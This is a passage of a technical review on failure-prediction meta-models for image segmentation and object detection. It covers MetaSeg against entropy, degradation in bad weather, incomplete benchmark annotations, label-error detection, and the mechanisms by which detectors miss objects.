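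They compared three rankings. The first uses the probability of failure from what they call the base predictor, a logistic model with 18 features for a segment's size, shape and confidence, plus its predicted class. The base predictor is a second trained model, so its probability is not the segmentation network's own confidence. This second model is closely related to MetaSeg and uses much the same measurements. The second ranking uses the probability from an adapted version of MetaSeg with 34 features. The third uses the entropy of the base predictor's probability, which is highest when that probability is 50%.

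Ranking by this entropy discards the segments whose correctness is most uncertain rather than those most likely to have failed. Suppose four segments have failure probabilities of 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05. Their entropies are 0.20, 0.61, 0.69 and 0.20. If only one segment is discarded, ranking by probability removes the first, which has almost certainly failed, while ranking by entropy removes the third. The first segment also has the same entropy as the fourth, which is almost certainly correct.

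MetaSeg should therefore remove more failures than entropy, and it did in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But it left slightly more failures than the base predictor's probability did in all twelve, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero in ten. The table shows results for the 200 Cityscapes images and the first group of ACDC images.

| Network and images | AUROC, base predictor | AUROC, MetaSeg | Failures kept, entropy | Failures kept, base predictor | Failures kept, MetaSeg |
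|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, Cityscapes | 0.838 | 0.842 | 26.4% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| DeepLab, ACDC | 0.747 | 0.707 | 59.1% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| OCRNet, Cityscapes | 0.839 | 0.838 | 28.8% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| OCRNet, ACDC | 0.791 | 0.756 | 51.4% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 0.812 | 0.736 | 38.9% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| SegFormer, ACDC | 0.756 | 0.709 | 55.7% | 53.7% | 53.9% |

This is consistent with MetaSeg's lead over mean pixel entropy in the original tests, because the comparison here is with another trained model. A developer who already has something like the base predictor gains nothing by adding MetaSeg as a filter, but one who has only the segmentation network's raw output might still gain a lot.

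Entropy is a sensible choice for a different purpose, keeping the segments whose failure probabilities are most informative, for example to pass those probabilities on to another system. Log loss measures this by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Kang and colleagues give an artificial example in which two rankings keep the same segments except for one. The first ranking keeps a segment that failed and had a failure probability of 0.99, for a log loss of 0.01. The second keeps a correct segment with a failure probability of 0.50, for a log loss of 0.69. The first ranking therefore has the lower log loss, even though it keeps one more failure.

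The same conflict appears in the real data. MetaSeg had a worse log loss than entropy in all twelve comparisons. When the researchers adjusted MetaSeg's ranking to lower its log loss, the loss for DeepLab on the 200 Cityscapes images fell from 0.426 to 0.417, but the share of failures among the retained segments rose from 24.7% to 26.5%.

### How a higher AUROC can leave more failures

In the first row of the table, MetaSeg had the higher AUROC (0.8420 compared with 0.8375) but left more failures (24.71% compared with 24.46%). This could happen in a hypothetical image with ten segments, three of them false, if a system discards only the most suspect segment.

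| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th to 10th | AUROC | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | real | false | false | false | real | real | 0.86 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| B | false | real | real | false | false | real | 0.81 | 2 of 9 (22%) |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a false and a real segment. Ranking A orders 18 of them correctly and ranking B 17, so A has the higher AUROC. But A's only mistake is to rank a real segment first, which matters most when the system discards just the first segment. AUROC gives equal weight to pairs far down the list, which don't affect that decision.

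The two measures can also produce a reversal because they combine images differently. Kang and colleagues calculated AUROC over the segments of all images together, but averaged the failure rate image by image. Suppose an easy image has ten segments, one of them false, and a hard image has ten segments, five of them false. A predictor rates every segment of the hard image as more suspect than every segment of the easy one, and orders the segments within each image at random. Its AUROC over both images is 0.74 on average, but it does no better than chance at choosing which segment to discard within an image. Similarly, the coding agents' Dice estimators could rank patients but not revisions of one patient's mask.

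Kang and colleagues don't claim to know which of these effects explains the DeepLab result. The difference is also tiny, roughly one extra false segment in every five images, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.475 points.

A further check casts more doubt on the reversal. The researchers trained their version of MetaSeg only on segments with an interior but also applied it to segments without one, setting the missing interior averages to zero, the value for complete certainty. When they repeated the comparison using only segments with an interior, MetaSeg left slightly fewer failures than the base predictor for DeepLab on these images (19.58% versus 19.75%), a difference that could be due to chance. For SegFormer, the restriction raised MetaSeg's AUROC on the same images from 0.736 to 0.805, level with the base predictor.

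The broader result is more robust. With this restriction, MetaSeg still beat entropy in all twelve comparisons. It still showed no clear advantage over the base predictor in any of them, and was clearly worse than the base predictor in five.

### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

For DeepLab, MetaSeg's AUROC fell from 0.842 on the 200 Cityscapes images to 0.707 on each of the two ACDC groups. The share of false segments among those it kept after filtering rose from 25% to 57–58%.

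Most of that rise comes from the segmentation network. The filter discards only a tenth of the segments, so even a perfect ranking would have left at least 46% false. The network also produced more segments, about 139 per image in the first ACDC group compared with 93 on Cityscapes. A fixed quota can remove a useful share of the errors in good weather but is far too small when the network makes so many mistakes.

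But the fall in AUROC shows that the predictor had also become worse at telling good segments from bad ones. MetaSeg's probabilities got worse too, with their average log loss rising from 0.455 to 0.641 in the first ACDC group. A predictor that gave every segment a 50% chance of failure would have had a log loss of 0.693.

The base predictor's AUROC fell somewhat less, from 0.838 to 0.747. The pattern was the same for OCRNet, and it held for both networks among segments with an interior. One possible reason is that MetaSeg uses the average probability of each of the 19 classes, whose relationship to errors may change more with the weather than that of simpler features. Kang and colleagues did not test this. They also didn't retrain either predictor on ACDC, so it is unclear how far a few hundred labelled images of bad weather would have restored their performance.

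This weakness matters because a driving system most needs to identify wrong predictions in bad weather. Park and colleagues saw a similar decline with boxes, where their estimate of a detector's accuracy on each image became much less reliable in artificial fog. An AUROC measured in good weather is a poor guide to performance in bad weather, so a developer has to measure AUROC separately for each condition in which the system will operate.

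### Relearning from the existing features

Like MetaSeg's logistic model, the base predictor may be too simple to use all the information in its features. To test this, Kang and colleagues trained two models on the base predictor's probability and its 37 original features. One was a logistic model that allowed curved relationships and interactions between features, and the other used gradient boosting.

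For comparison, they trained the same models on the probability alone. They also trained them on the probability plus 37 columns calculated from it, to test whether having more columns helped even without new information. Because the probability came from a model trained on labels, they divided the images into five groups and kept each test group's labels out of both stages of training.

Using the full set of features instead of the probability alone improved the predictions for all three networks and both kinds of model. Log loss, which was around 0.44 to 0.50 with the probability alone, fell by 0.004 to 0.012, or about 1% to 3%. Gradient boosting improved more than the logistic model every time, as in the earlier experiments with segments. When the researchers used the new predictions instead of entropy to choose which 90% of segments to keep, the log loss of the retained segments was 0.002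 to 0.004 lower, an improvement of less than 1%.

So there was a little unused information. The researchers measured the gain only in log loss on Cityscapes, which doesn't show that the new models would remove more false segments or that the gain would hold in different weather.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The only comparisons they fixed before looking at the final 400 ACDC images concerned log loss. They compared three alternative rankings with entropy for each network, and entropy did better in all nine comparisons. They added the MetaSeg comparisons on these images afterwards. The twelve results share the same 1,306 images, so they are not independent confirmations, and the intervals include no correction for the number of comparisons. The ACDC images also come from few video sequences, 21 in one group and 33 in the other, and similar neighbouring frames probably make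 the MetaSeg intervals too narrow.

The 10% quota also counts a segment of a few pixels as much as a bus. In one street scene that the researchers examined closely, the ten segments that a modified ranking kept and the original discarded each covered 1 to 46 pixels. Differences in the failure rate may therefore come largely from segments too small for any driving system to act on. A count weighted by size, or limited to segments above a minimum size, would be more informative for safety.

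### Real objects that count as false positives

All of these results depend on the annotations. In the examples that Schubert and colleagues show, MetaDetect gave high probabilities of being correct, and high estimated IoUs, to boxes around objects that the KITTI annotations had missed. An evaluation counts these predictions as errors by the meta-model, even though they were right.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* shows how common such omissions are. Its researchers had the images of four well-known datasets reannotated. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, two others drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. Experts also reviewed 500 or 600 images per dataset and counted the objects missing from the old and new annotations.

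| Dataset | Increase in annotated objects | Missing before | Missing after | Large, clear objects newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels high with an agreed class probability of at least 80%, relative to the original number of annotations. It is the fairest measure of carelessness by the original annotators. The much larger figures for KITTI come partly from "don't care" regions, where the annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled. In COCO, some of the new boxes replace a single box around a group. Most of the others mark objects that are small, partly hidden or crowded together.

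Wrong classes were rare, but 21% of the original COCO boxes were noticeably misaligned, or 9.5% counting only large, clear objects. Misaligned boxes distort the training targets for meta-regression, because a detector that outlines an object better than the annotator did gets a lower IoU.

The new annotations still omit between 4% and 12% of objects, and experts found about as many wrong class labels as before.

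### How missing labels distort training and testing

A meta-model learns to predict whether a box matches an annotation, and this is not quite the same as whether the box contains an object. Suppose a box with features $x$ contains a real object with probability $g(x)$, and annotators overlook such objects with probability $\varepsilon(x)$. The probability that the meta-model learns is then

$$P(\text{match} \mid x) = \big(1 - \varepsilon(x)\big)\, g(x)$$

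Annotators overlook small and hidden objects far more often than large ones, which can change how the meta-model ranks detections. If they overlooked 10% of objects of every kind, all the probabilities would be 10% too low but the ranking would stay the same. But suppose 90% of boxes around small, distant figures contain a real pedestrian, and annotators skip 40% of these pedestrians. The meta-model learns a probability of 0.54. If 60% of a certain kind of large, blurry box contain a pedestrian and annotators skip only 2% of those, it learns 0.59 and ranks these less reliable boxes higher.

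Missing labels can also make a good meta-model look worse in a test. Let $\lambda$ be the share of supposed false positives that are really unlabelled objects, and let $A$ be the AUROC the meta-model would have with correct labels. If it treats unlabelled objects just like labelled ones, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\lambda)A + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

because it can't separate real objects from other real objects. With 100 supposed false positives, 30 of them real, even a perfect meta-model would score only 0.85.

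A meta-model that has learned to flag as errors the kinds of object that annotators skip would score higher. If it ranked all 100 unmatched boxes as more suspect than the matched ones, its AUROC would be 1, even though 30 of the unmatched boxes are correct. When the training and test labels have the same gaps, repeating those gaps raises the meta-model's score. A high AUROC on KITTI, such as MetaDetect's 96%, can therefore mean either that few of the supposed false positives were real objects or that the meta-model had learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out.

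Detectors do learn such habits. The researchers who made the new labels tested YOLOv8, which they had trained on KITTI's original labels, against both the old and new labels on the same images. Its average precision was 74.7% on the old labels and 26.7% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description and had not learned KITTI's conventions, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, overtaking YOLOv8. On COCO, the new labels lowered both detectors' scores by about four or five points and did not change their order.

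### Searching for label errors

Disagreements between the meta-model and the annotation can also help repair faulty labels. If the annotation contradicts a prediction that the meta-model rates as almost certainly correct, the annotation may be wrong. Schubert and colleagues suggested this for boxes, and Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, developed it into a method for segments. They run a segmentation network on images not used to train it and collect every predicted segment that does not overlap an annotated region of the same class. A meta-model estimates the probability that each segment is real, and a person reviews those with the highest probabilities.

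To test this, they deleted labels of people, vehicles, cycles, traffic lights and road signs, and checked whether the method could find the missing labels. They used Cityscapes and images from the driving simulator CARLA, whose original labels have no errors. Smaller objects were more likely to lose their labels. At the highest setting, the chance of deletion was 50% for an object of 500 pixels and fell steadily to zero at 10,000 pixels.

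At the lowest setting, they deleted 166 labels from the Cityscapes validation images. Reviewing every supposed false positive of one network would have recovered 127 of them but required 2,117 fruitless checks. The meta-model's selection contained 96 of the deleted labels and 170 other segments, so a reviewer would have found an error in more than one in three segments instead of one in 18. The true rate was higher because some of the other segments were genuine label errors already in the dataset. In CARLA, the selection contained 131 deleted labels and only 12 other segments.

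The meta-model worked even though it was trained on annotations with the same kind of gaps. Gaps in the segmentation network's own training labels did more harm. At the highest deletion rate on Cityscapes, the method found 61% of the deleted labels when the network was trained on complete labels, but only 46% when half of the smallest objects were also unlabeled in its training data. The network then missed some of these objects, and the method can't recover them because it only checks objects that the network predicts.

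To find real label errors, Rottmann and Reese reviewed the 200 most suspicious segments in each of several datasets and counted an error only if there was no doubt. Between 47.5% and 67% of the segments in each dataset were label errors, including 106 in the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Because the review covered only the most suspicious segments, these figures do not show how many errors remain among the rest.

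*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) measures how strongly a detector's predictions disagree with the given labels by adding up the training losses for class and position from both stages of a two-stage detector. A high sum suggests a faulty label. The paper reports that up to 71.5% of the label errors the method flagged in public test sets were genuine, and 97% in a private dataset.

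The re-annotated datasets were a harder test because they show the real errors throughout each dataset, not only those at the top of a list. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for several methods.

| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 23.4% | 38.2% | 59.7% | 36.7% |
| MetaDetect | 18.7% | 26.4% | 19.9% | 21.2% |
| ObjectLab, an existing label checker | 18.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% | 14.7% |
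| Loss inspection | 15.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Sorting the supposed false positives by the detector's score beat every specialised method at finding label errors on every dataset. At its best threshold on COCO, this method found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the boxes it selected were label errors. Loss inspection had to use a different detector from the other methods, so its results are not fully comparable.

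MetaDetect's poor result is surprising because it clearly beat the score at finding false positives in 2020. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* suggests that its IoU-based signal adds little here. The training labels may also have contributed. If MetaDetect learned from the original annotations, as meta-models normally do, it would have learned to treat detections of the kinds of objects annotators leave out as errors. It trailed the score most on KITTI, which has the most missing labels, and the score there came from Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on KITTI. A detector trained on other data may therefore be better for finding label errors than a meta-model trained on the faulty labels.

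*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) instead trains a model directly on simulated label errors, for both boxes and segments. Methods that did well on simulated errors performed poorly on real ones, so the most useful test of this approach would be on real errors.

Checking the suspicious predictions by hand takes little time. In the re-annotation project, collecting 11 opinions on the class of one object took 17 to 21 seconds of work in total, so 1,000 boxes would take five or six hours. Difficult boxes took longer, at about 50 seconds for 22 opinions.

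Reviewers should not see the model's answer first. Annotators who saw a suggested class tended to accept it. This raised the measured probability of the suggested class by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but there was no such effect on KITTI. A reviewer who knows that the meta-model rated a box as correct could easily confirm an object that isn't there, and the supposedly corrected labels would then inflate the meta-model's score in the next test.

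## Why missed objects are harder to flag than spurious detections

When a network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, it outputs a box or segment that a meta-model can assess. When it misses a real pedestrian, its output for that place is simply road. There are four reasons to expect missed objects to be harder to flag than false positives:

1. A false positive comes with a region to score, and a missed object does not.
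2. The places where a network could have missed an object vastly outnumber its predictions.
3. A network that finds only background is often confident.
4. The annotated images may contain too few missed objects to train a meta-model.

These reasons are not equally strong, and the whole argument faces a serious objection. Detectors often compute a good box for an object and then discard that box. Many missed objects therefore leave traces.

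### No region to score

An object that the network missed completely has no row in the table a meta-model learns from. *IMPACT-Seg* shows the consequences for two networks tested on 500 CT and MRI scans. One network processes a few neighbouring slices at a time, and the other processes three-dimensional blocks. An organ or other structure counted as a failure if its Dice was below 0.7.

The best warning score, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, was the disagreement among five copies of a network, averaged over the predicted structure. Each copy was trained on a different part of the data. A reviewer who checked the most suspect 20% of structures would have found 75% of the slice network's failures and 81% of the block network's. But the slice network missed 75 structures entirely and the block network missed 88, and these had no score.

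Missed objects made up only about 2% of all failures. If the AUROC included them as failures that the score ranked last, it would fall by about two points. The gap is small in this setting, and software could catch some of the missed objects by checking for expected organs. A scan of the abdomen should show a liver, so a program can flag an output that contains none. The program would also have to know which part of the body the scan covers, because a scan may end above an organ.

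Street scenes and tumour scans come with no list of objects that must be present, so a method that looks for missed objects has to choose which regions to check. For example, in *Benefits of spatial uncertainty aggregation for segmentation in digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström (2024) search for missed metastases in the regions that a segmentation network predicts to be free of tumour. This gives the method regions to score, but most images contain far more background than predicted objects.

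### Far more places to check

Suppose a test catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. The table shows what happens if a developer applies it first to a detector's final boxes and then to the candidate boxes that the detector rejected.

| | Final boxes | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 10,000 |
| Errors among them | 2 false positives | 3 missed objects |
| Errors flagged | 1.8 | 2.7 |
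| Other boxes flagged | 0.4 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 0.5% |

The test has an AUROC of 0.925 in both columns, and only the base rate differs. For half of its flags on rejected candidates to be right, the test could flag only about 0.03% of the correctly rejected ones, instead of 5%.

The example exaggerates the problem somewhat because it treats every candidate as a separate place, when many candidates overlap. If a method merged them into groups of 20, it would have 500 places to check, 3 of them with a missed object. The same test would then raise about 25 false alarms and 2.7 correct ones. This is a large improvement, but still only about 10% of the flags would be right. The method could also skip places where the detector has already output a box.

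Detectors differ greatly in how many candidates they compute. According to *What's in the Black Box?*, Faster R-CNN selects 1,000 candidates from a 640 × 480 pixel image, while RetinaNet scores a box at each of 163,206 starting positions. On the COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN missed an average of 2.1 objects per image and RetinaNet missed 2.4. A test that wrongly flags 5% of candidates would produce about 50 false alarms per image for Faster R-CNN and about 8,000 for RetinaNet, before any merging.

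Segmentation has the same problem, because every pixel predicted as background could belong to a missed object. In 2019, Rottmann and colleagues wrote that future work should aim for methods that find false negatives without producing too many false positives.

### Confident background

Even a search through the whole background would work if networks were visibly uncertain wherever they had missed something. One reason why they often aren't is class imbalance. As Rottmann and colleagues point out, pedestrians cover few pixels even in images that show several of them. A network learns these frequencies along with the appearance of each class. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class $y$ for a pixel with appearance $x$ is

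$$f(y \mid x) \propto f(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

where $f(x \mid y)$ describes how typical the appearance is of the class and $p(y)$ is how common the class is at that position in the image.

Suppose that, at some position, 1% of pixels in the training images are pedestrian and 99% are road. A new pixel has an appearance that is 20 times as common among pedestrian pixels as among road pixels. The odds that it is a pedestrian are 20 × 1/99 = 0.20, or a probability of 17%, so the network gives road a probability of 83% and labels the pixel as road. With 19 classes, the normalised entropy is only 0.15. An even split between road and pavement, which is common along a kerb, gives 0.24. The output therefore shows little of the strong visual evidence for a pedestrian, and ranking pixels by entropy would flag an ordinary kerb before this pixel.

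The network's probabilities are correct in this example because five out of six such pixels really are road, so recalibration would not help. Dividing the probabilities by the class frequencies would restore the evidence, and one method for finding missed objects does this.

A dental study gives an extreme example of a network confidently labeling pixels as background. Mim (2026), in *Beyond Ground Truth*, trained a U-Net, a common medical segmentation network, on close-up X-rays of teeth. On 500 test images, 187 masks had a Dice score below 0.70. The network's confidence separated these from the acceptable masks with an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. One almost empty mask had a confidence of 99.96%.

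A segmentation network outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to the target, and a probability close to 0 counts as confident. When the network finds nothing, nearly every pixel has a probability close to 0. Suppose that confidence is the average, over all pixels, of the probability of the more likely label, and that the target covers 2% of the image. A good mask might score 99.7%, because the pixels along its outline are uncertain. An empty mask can easily score higher because it has no outline.

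An average confidence of 99.96% also leaves little room for low confidence on the missed target. Even if the target's pixels accounted for the entire 0.04% shortfall, the network would have labelled them as background with an average confidence of 98%.

Mim repeated the test with other cut-offs, and the results fit this explanation. The AUROC of confidence fell to 0.35 when only masks with a Dice below 0.60 counted as poor, and rose to 0.55 when the cut-off was 0.80. Confidence was therefore most misleading about the worst masks. A score that combined confidence with the sharpness of the mask's edges, its number of separate pieces and its area reached an AUROC of 0.84. The area probably helps with almost empty masks, although Mim did not test the components separately. The study covers one dataset and one network, whose average Dice was only 0.70, so the figures may not apply to better networks.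 But any confidence score that averages over a mostly empty image has the same weakness.

### Uncertainty over missed lesions

Networks are not always confident about the objects they miss. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* has the most detailed evidence on this. Its researchers trained five copies of a segmentation network with different random starting values and averaged their probabilities. They measured the disagreement among the copies at each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as

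$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the lesion probability from copy $k$, $K$ is the number of copies and $H$ is entropy. If every copy is unsure in the same way, the two terms cancel out. $U$ is high only if the copies contradict one another, as these invented voxels show.

| Lesion probabilities from the five copies | Average | Label | $U$, in bits |
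|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | background | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | background | 0.51 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.55 | lesion | 0.66 |

If the first two voxels belong to real lesions, the averaged network has missed both. Only the second miss shows up as disagreement between the copies, because one copy found that lesion. When all copies miss a lesion in the same way, their disagreement is zero and gives no sign of the error.

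In each of 247 validation scans, the researchers calculated the median disagreement for each kind of voxel. It was low for correctly labelled voxels, higher for missed lesion voxels and highest for false-positive ones. The values for missed lesions also varied more than those for false positives, probably because all five copies missed some lesions, while only some copies missed others. Disagreement was therefore significantly better at identifying false-positive voxels than missed ones.

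That comparison left out the correctly labelled background. The researchers measured how well disagreement separates missed lesion voxels from correctly detected ones, but a user has to find missed lesions among healthy tissue. Disagreement might even separate those two better, since background voxels had low disagreement. But a whole-body scan contains so much healthy tissue that even a small share of uncertain background could make the missed lesions hard to find. The published AUROC values are therefore weak evidence of how useful an alarm for missed lesions would be.

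The researchers show several lesions that the averaged network missed even though disagreement was raised across the whole lesion. To use this information, they trained a second set of five networks that received the disagreement map alongside the PET and CT images. They tested these networks on held-out scans from the same collection and on scans from a different one. The table gives the volume of missed lesions and of false lesions, averaged over scans with cancer.

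| Test scans | Missed volume, original | Missed volume, with map | False volume, original | False volume, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 13.6 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Different collection | 17.9 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17.9 |

The new networks missed about a third less, so the map probably contains information about missed lesions. Longer training cannot explain the improvement, because the new networks trained for 90 epochs (training rounds) and the original ones for 120.

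However, the new networks produced more than twice the false volume on the first collection and three times as much on the second. In one example, the original networks disagreed about a region without any lesion, and the new ones marked a lesion there. The false volume also rose on scans of people without cancer, from 12.3 to 21.1. Average Dice fell slightly on the first collection, from 62.0 to 61.7, and rose slightly on the second, from 64.7 to 65.3. A doctor who checks every marked region may accept the extra false volume, since deleting a false lesion is easier than finding a missed one. The benefit is less clear for an automatic system.

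### Examples to learn from

General-purpose detectors usually miss enough objects to train a meta-model. In *What's in the Black Box?*, a detector missed 16.5% to 48.5% of objects, depending on the images. Faster R-CNN alone missed 10,464 of the 36,335 objects in the COCO validation images. These figures include objects with a badly placed or wrongly labelled box, but Faster R-CNN still missed close to 5,000 objects when those are excluded.

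Entirely missed organs are too rare to give a meta-model much to learn from. In *IMPACT-Seg*, there are only 75 and 88 such cases out of more than 25,000 structures, and they are spread across many different organs. Rarity is probably also a problem for the most dangerous errors in driving, such as failing to detect a large pedestrian close to the car. A detector's misses are likely to be mostly small, hidden or blurred objects, and a meta-model trained on them may not recognise the rare miss of a large, clear one.

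Annotation errors make missed objects even harder to flag. If both the detector and the annotator overlook a distant cyclist, the training data labels that patch of the image as background with no error. The meta-model then learns to predict no error in similar patches.

### Five ways to miss an object

When a detector misses an object, it has often still found something at that location, although the argument so far has assumed otherwise. *What's in the Black Box?* traces each missed object back through the detector to find the step that failed. It uses the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, discards candidates with a score below 0.3, and distinguishes five failure mechanisms.

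| Mechanism | What happened | What is left to score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate fitted the object | At most a badly placed box nearby |
| Regressor | A candidate fitted the object until the detector adjusted its edges | A misplaced candidate |
| Background classification | A candidate fitted, but its score was too low for every class | A well-placed rejected candidate |
| Interclass classification | A candidate fitted, but only a wrong class reached the required score | Usually a final box with the wrong class |
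| Classifier calibration | A candidate fitted and had the right class and a sufficient score, but NMS deleted it | A well-placed deleted candidate and the box that replaced it |

Classifier calibration is the least obvious of these. Suppose one candidate box has an IoU of 0.80 with a pedestrian and a score of 0.55, while another has an IoU of only 0.45 but a score of 0.60. If the two boxes overlap strongly, NMS keeps only the second because its score is higher. No final box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the pedestrian, so the pedestrian counts as missed, even though the detector had computed a good box with the right label.

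To assign a mechanism, the researchers first look for well-placed boxes after the detector has adjusted their edges. If they find any, their scores determine which of the three classification mechanisms applies. Otherwise, they check whether any box was well placed before the adjustment. They attribute the miss to the regressor if one was, and to the proposal process if none was.

They applied this to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO and on ExDark, a collection of 7,363 photographs taken in poor light.

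| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects missed | 28.8% | 32.7% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| *Share of missed objects:* | | | | |
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
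| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

On COCO, Faster R-CNN had computed a well-placed box for 77.5% of the objects it missed, and RetinaNet had done so for 94%. The detectors then gave the box too low a score, the wrong class, or a lower score than a worse box. Larger feature extractors slightly reduced the number of missed objects but hardly changed these percentages.

### How useful the traces are

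The most useful trace of a missed object is a flawed box in the final output, because an ordinary meta-model for false positives can flag it. The researchers also sorted the missed objects by the error types of Bolya and colleagues, which depend only on the final boxes. About half of the missed objects (47% for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet) had no final box that explained the error. The others had a box with the wrong class, a poor position or both. Following up an alarm on that box would probably reveal the missed object, as with the bus labelled as a truck. At this score threshold, then, the asymmetry between false positives and missed objects affects only about half of the misses.

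This is more than the combined share of interclass classification and classifier calibration, which is under 20% on COCO. For the same object, the mechanism of an error can differ from how the error looks in the output. A detector may reject a well-placed candidate as background but keep a badly placed one with a higher score. The mechanism is then background classification, but the output contains a poorly placed box. This is why most errors that look like poor localisation come from wrong scores, while the step that adjusts the boxes' edges almost never fails.

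Sometimes the final output contains no flawed box to flag. In a crowd, NMS may remove the only good box for one pedestrian in favour of a correct box for a neighbour. The remaining box is correct, so a meta-model should not flag it.

For background classification, the trace is a rejected candidate, and its usefulness depends on the detector. RetinaNet places boxes of several shapes and sizes all over every image regardless of content, so one of them will fit almost any object. A well-placed candidate is therefore no evidence that the detector responded to the object, and any evidence has to come from the candidate's score or features. The trace is useful if a missed pedestrian's best candidate scores 0.25 and ordinary background rarely exceeds 0.05, but not if both score around 0.02. The study reports how many candidates scored below 0.3, but not how far below.

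Faster R-CNN's candidates are more informative because a region proposal network has already selected them. This network scores each starting position for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, and keeps only the best 1,000 boxes. For every background-classification miss, these boxes included one that fitted the object. The researchers therefore suggest that a high proposal score with no corresponding final box be treated as a sign of a missed object.

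They didn't test this suggestion, and the base rate counts against it. The proposal network forwards 1,000 boxes even if the image contains only a few objects, so selection is weak evidence that a box contains a missed object. On COCO, the detector misses slightly more than one object per image by classifying it as background. Many of the other boxes surround objects that the detector found, or things outside its 80 classes, such as a lamp or a tree. A high score for one of these boxes would be correct but would not mean that the detector had missed an object it was supposed to find. The suggestion would work only if missed objects ranked near the top of the 1,000.

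The results may not carry over to newer detectors. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet date from 2015 and 2017, and both rely on a dense grid of starting positions and on NMS. A detection transformer does not use NMS, so it cannot lose a good box that way, but it makes only a few hundred predictions and may have no well-placed box for some of the objects it misses. *What's in the Black Box?* leaves such detectors to future work.

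The traces also depend on where the detector operates. The researchers tested both detectors on two sets of images from robots. In one, a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, so the objects appeared at unusual angles. Interclass classification caused roughly 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's. In most of these cases the detector found the object but mislabeled it, so a good meta-model for false positives could have flagged many of these misses.

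The other set came from robots searching underground for survivors, backpacks and fire extinguishers. In this set, background classification caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Checking the final boxes would have revealed far fewer of the missed objects. Flagging the rest would have required checking the rejected candidates or using evidence from outside the detector's output, such as other video frames. A developer can determine which situation applies by running the same diagnosis on a few hundred annotated images from the place where the detector will work.

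## Finding missed objects in a model's own rejected candidates

Many missed objects leave a trace in the network's output, such as a well-placed box with too low a score, or a patch of "road" pixels with a slightly raised probability of "person". To recover these objects, a developer can first make the network more sensitive, so that it also reports candidates it would otherwise have rejected. This adds many false positives, so a meta-model then removes as many of them as it can. The meta-model only has to classify a list of segments or boxes, instead of searching the whole background.

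### Dividing by the class frequency

The standard rule of labelling each pixel with its most probable class works against rare classes, as the earlier example of a pedestrian on a road showed. The maximum-likelihood rule corrects this by dividing each probability by the frequency of the class:

$$\hat{y}_z = \arg\max_y \frac{f_z(y)}{p_z(y)}$$

Here $f_z(y)$ is the network's probability, as before, and $p_z(y)$ is the share of training images in which pixel $z$ belongs to class $y$.

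Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.08 for person, and 33% of the training images show road at this position while 1% show a person. Dividing each probability by the class's frequency gives road 0.90/0.33 = 2.7 and person 0.08/0.01 = 8, so the pixel is labeled "person" unless another class scores higher. Person scores higher than road here whenever its probability exceeds 3% of road's.

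By Bayes' theorem, this division leaves only the likelihood, which describes how typical the pixel's appearance is for that class. The rule requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, tested it on a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 street images, including motorways and country roads. Driveable ground covers more than 100 times as many pixels as people do. On 200 test images, the share of people that the network missed entirely fell from 36% to 17%. But the number of predicted person segments rose from 289 to 857, compared with 368 in the annotations, and the mean IoU over all classes fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

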